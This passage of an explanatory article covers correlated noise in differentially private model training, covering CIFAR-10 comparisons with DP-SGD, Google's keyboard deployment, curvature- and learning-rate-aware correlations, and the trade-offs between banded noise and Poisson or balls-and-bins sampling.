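Less noise in the running sums usually makes the trained model more accurate. Pillutla and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Correlated noise without random sampling gave higher accuracy than DP-SGD with sampling when ε was 3 or more. Correlated noise with sampling was more accurate than DP-SGD at every ε tested.

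The network had only about half a million parameters and was trained on batches of 500, which are small for private training. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the gain at a fixed, modest amount of computing than for the best accuracy private training can achieve.

Google has used correlated noise to train next-word prediction models for its mobile keyboard. The company says one of them was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal privacy guarantee.

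The method suits phones because the server can't choose them at random. A phone is available only when idle, charging and on a suitable network, and this varies with the time of day, so a guarantee that relies on secret random sampling would be hard to verify. Minimum separation needs only a rule that each phone can follow by itself. Correlated noise can also be used with data that must stay in time order, such as a stream of recent messages or hospital records, which can't be sampled in random batches.

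### Fitting the noise to the training run

The standard designs minimise the noise in the running sums, which only approximates what matters to the trainer. Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, point out that these sums leave out the curvature of the loss. Where the loss surface forms a valley, later steps already correct part of the earlier noise, leaving less for the correlation to cancel.

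Gu and colleagues' method, NoiseCurve, estimates an upper limit on the curvature from unlabelled public data and uses it to set the correlation. The estimate uses no privacy budget because it doesn't involve the private records. They report accuracy gains of up to 4 per cent over a leading banded method, and some gain for every model, dataset and privacy budget they tested.

A falling learning rate weakens the cancellation. Suppose the rate halves between two rounds and the second round subtracts half of the first round's noise. The smaller step then removes only a quarter of that noise from the model. In *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training*, Kalinin and Andersson (2025) designed correlations that account for a falling learning rate. For an exponentially falling rate and a single pass through the data, they prove that the worst noise in any intermediate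 model grows as slowly with T as possible. Their correlations also improved accuracy in tests on CIFAR-10 and on film reviews.

Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *DP-λCGD*, returned to the simplest scheme, subtracting a fraction λ of the previous round's noise. The pseudorandom generator that produces the noise gives the same numbers again if it restarts from the same state, so the trainer can save that small state and regenerate the old noise. The method needs essentially no more memory than DP-SGD. It added less than 2 per cent to the running time for the larger models and 4.2 per cent for the smallest text model. Storing the noise in main memory and copying it to the GPU instead added up to 78 per cent.

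With k participations spaced evenly over T rounds, the noise in the running sums grows like √(kT) for DP-SGD, k + √k · T^(1/4) for this simple scheme with the best λ, and k + √k · ln T for the best correlation. The simple scheme therefore does nearly as well as the best correlation when k is large enough for the first term to dominate. In some tests, it gave more accurate models than correlations that left less noise in the running sums. Kalinin and colleagues conclude that the best λ depends on the learning task and recommend tuning it.

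Regenerating the noise also makes it important to protect the generator's state, since anyone who obtained that state could reproduce the noise and subtract it. The usual generators are not cryptographically secure, which Kalinin and colleagues acknowledge could weaken the privacy protection, though ordinary DP-SGD programs generally use the same kind.

### When to keep independent noise

Independent noise is the right choice for full batches, where neither correlation nor random sampling helps. But full batches are rarely worth the extra computation. In one calculation by Pillutla and colleagues, with 2,048 rounds and about 4,100 records, batches of 256 with correlated noise did nearly as well as full batches while using a sixteenth of the computation.

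With small batches and a strict privacy budget, random sampling can help more than correlated noise. In the same calculation, correlation gave most of the improvement at ε = 10, while sampling added a large further improvement at ε = 1. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, correlated noise without sampling had no clear advantage over sampled DP-SGD below ε = 3. A trainer who can draw batches at random and needs a small ε should therefore not give up sampling just to use correlated noise.

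Correlated noise and Poisson sampling can be combined, but they partly conflict. Poisson sampling can pick the same record in two neighbouring rounds, which is the worst case for correlated noise. With b bands, the trainer can avoid this by dividing the records into b groups and sampling from one group per round, in rotation. To keep the batches the same size, the trainer must then sample each record in the current group at b times the rate, which weakens the protection from sampling. More bands therefore cancel more noise but keep less of the benefit of sampling. A single band is ordinary DP-SGD, so a trainer who tries several values of b may find that independent noise is best.

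Kalinin and colleagues use balls-and-bins sampling instead, but keep each record in the same place in every epoch. The attacker doesn't know which place that is, and the record's participations are exactly one epoch apart.
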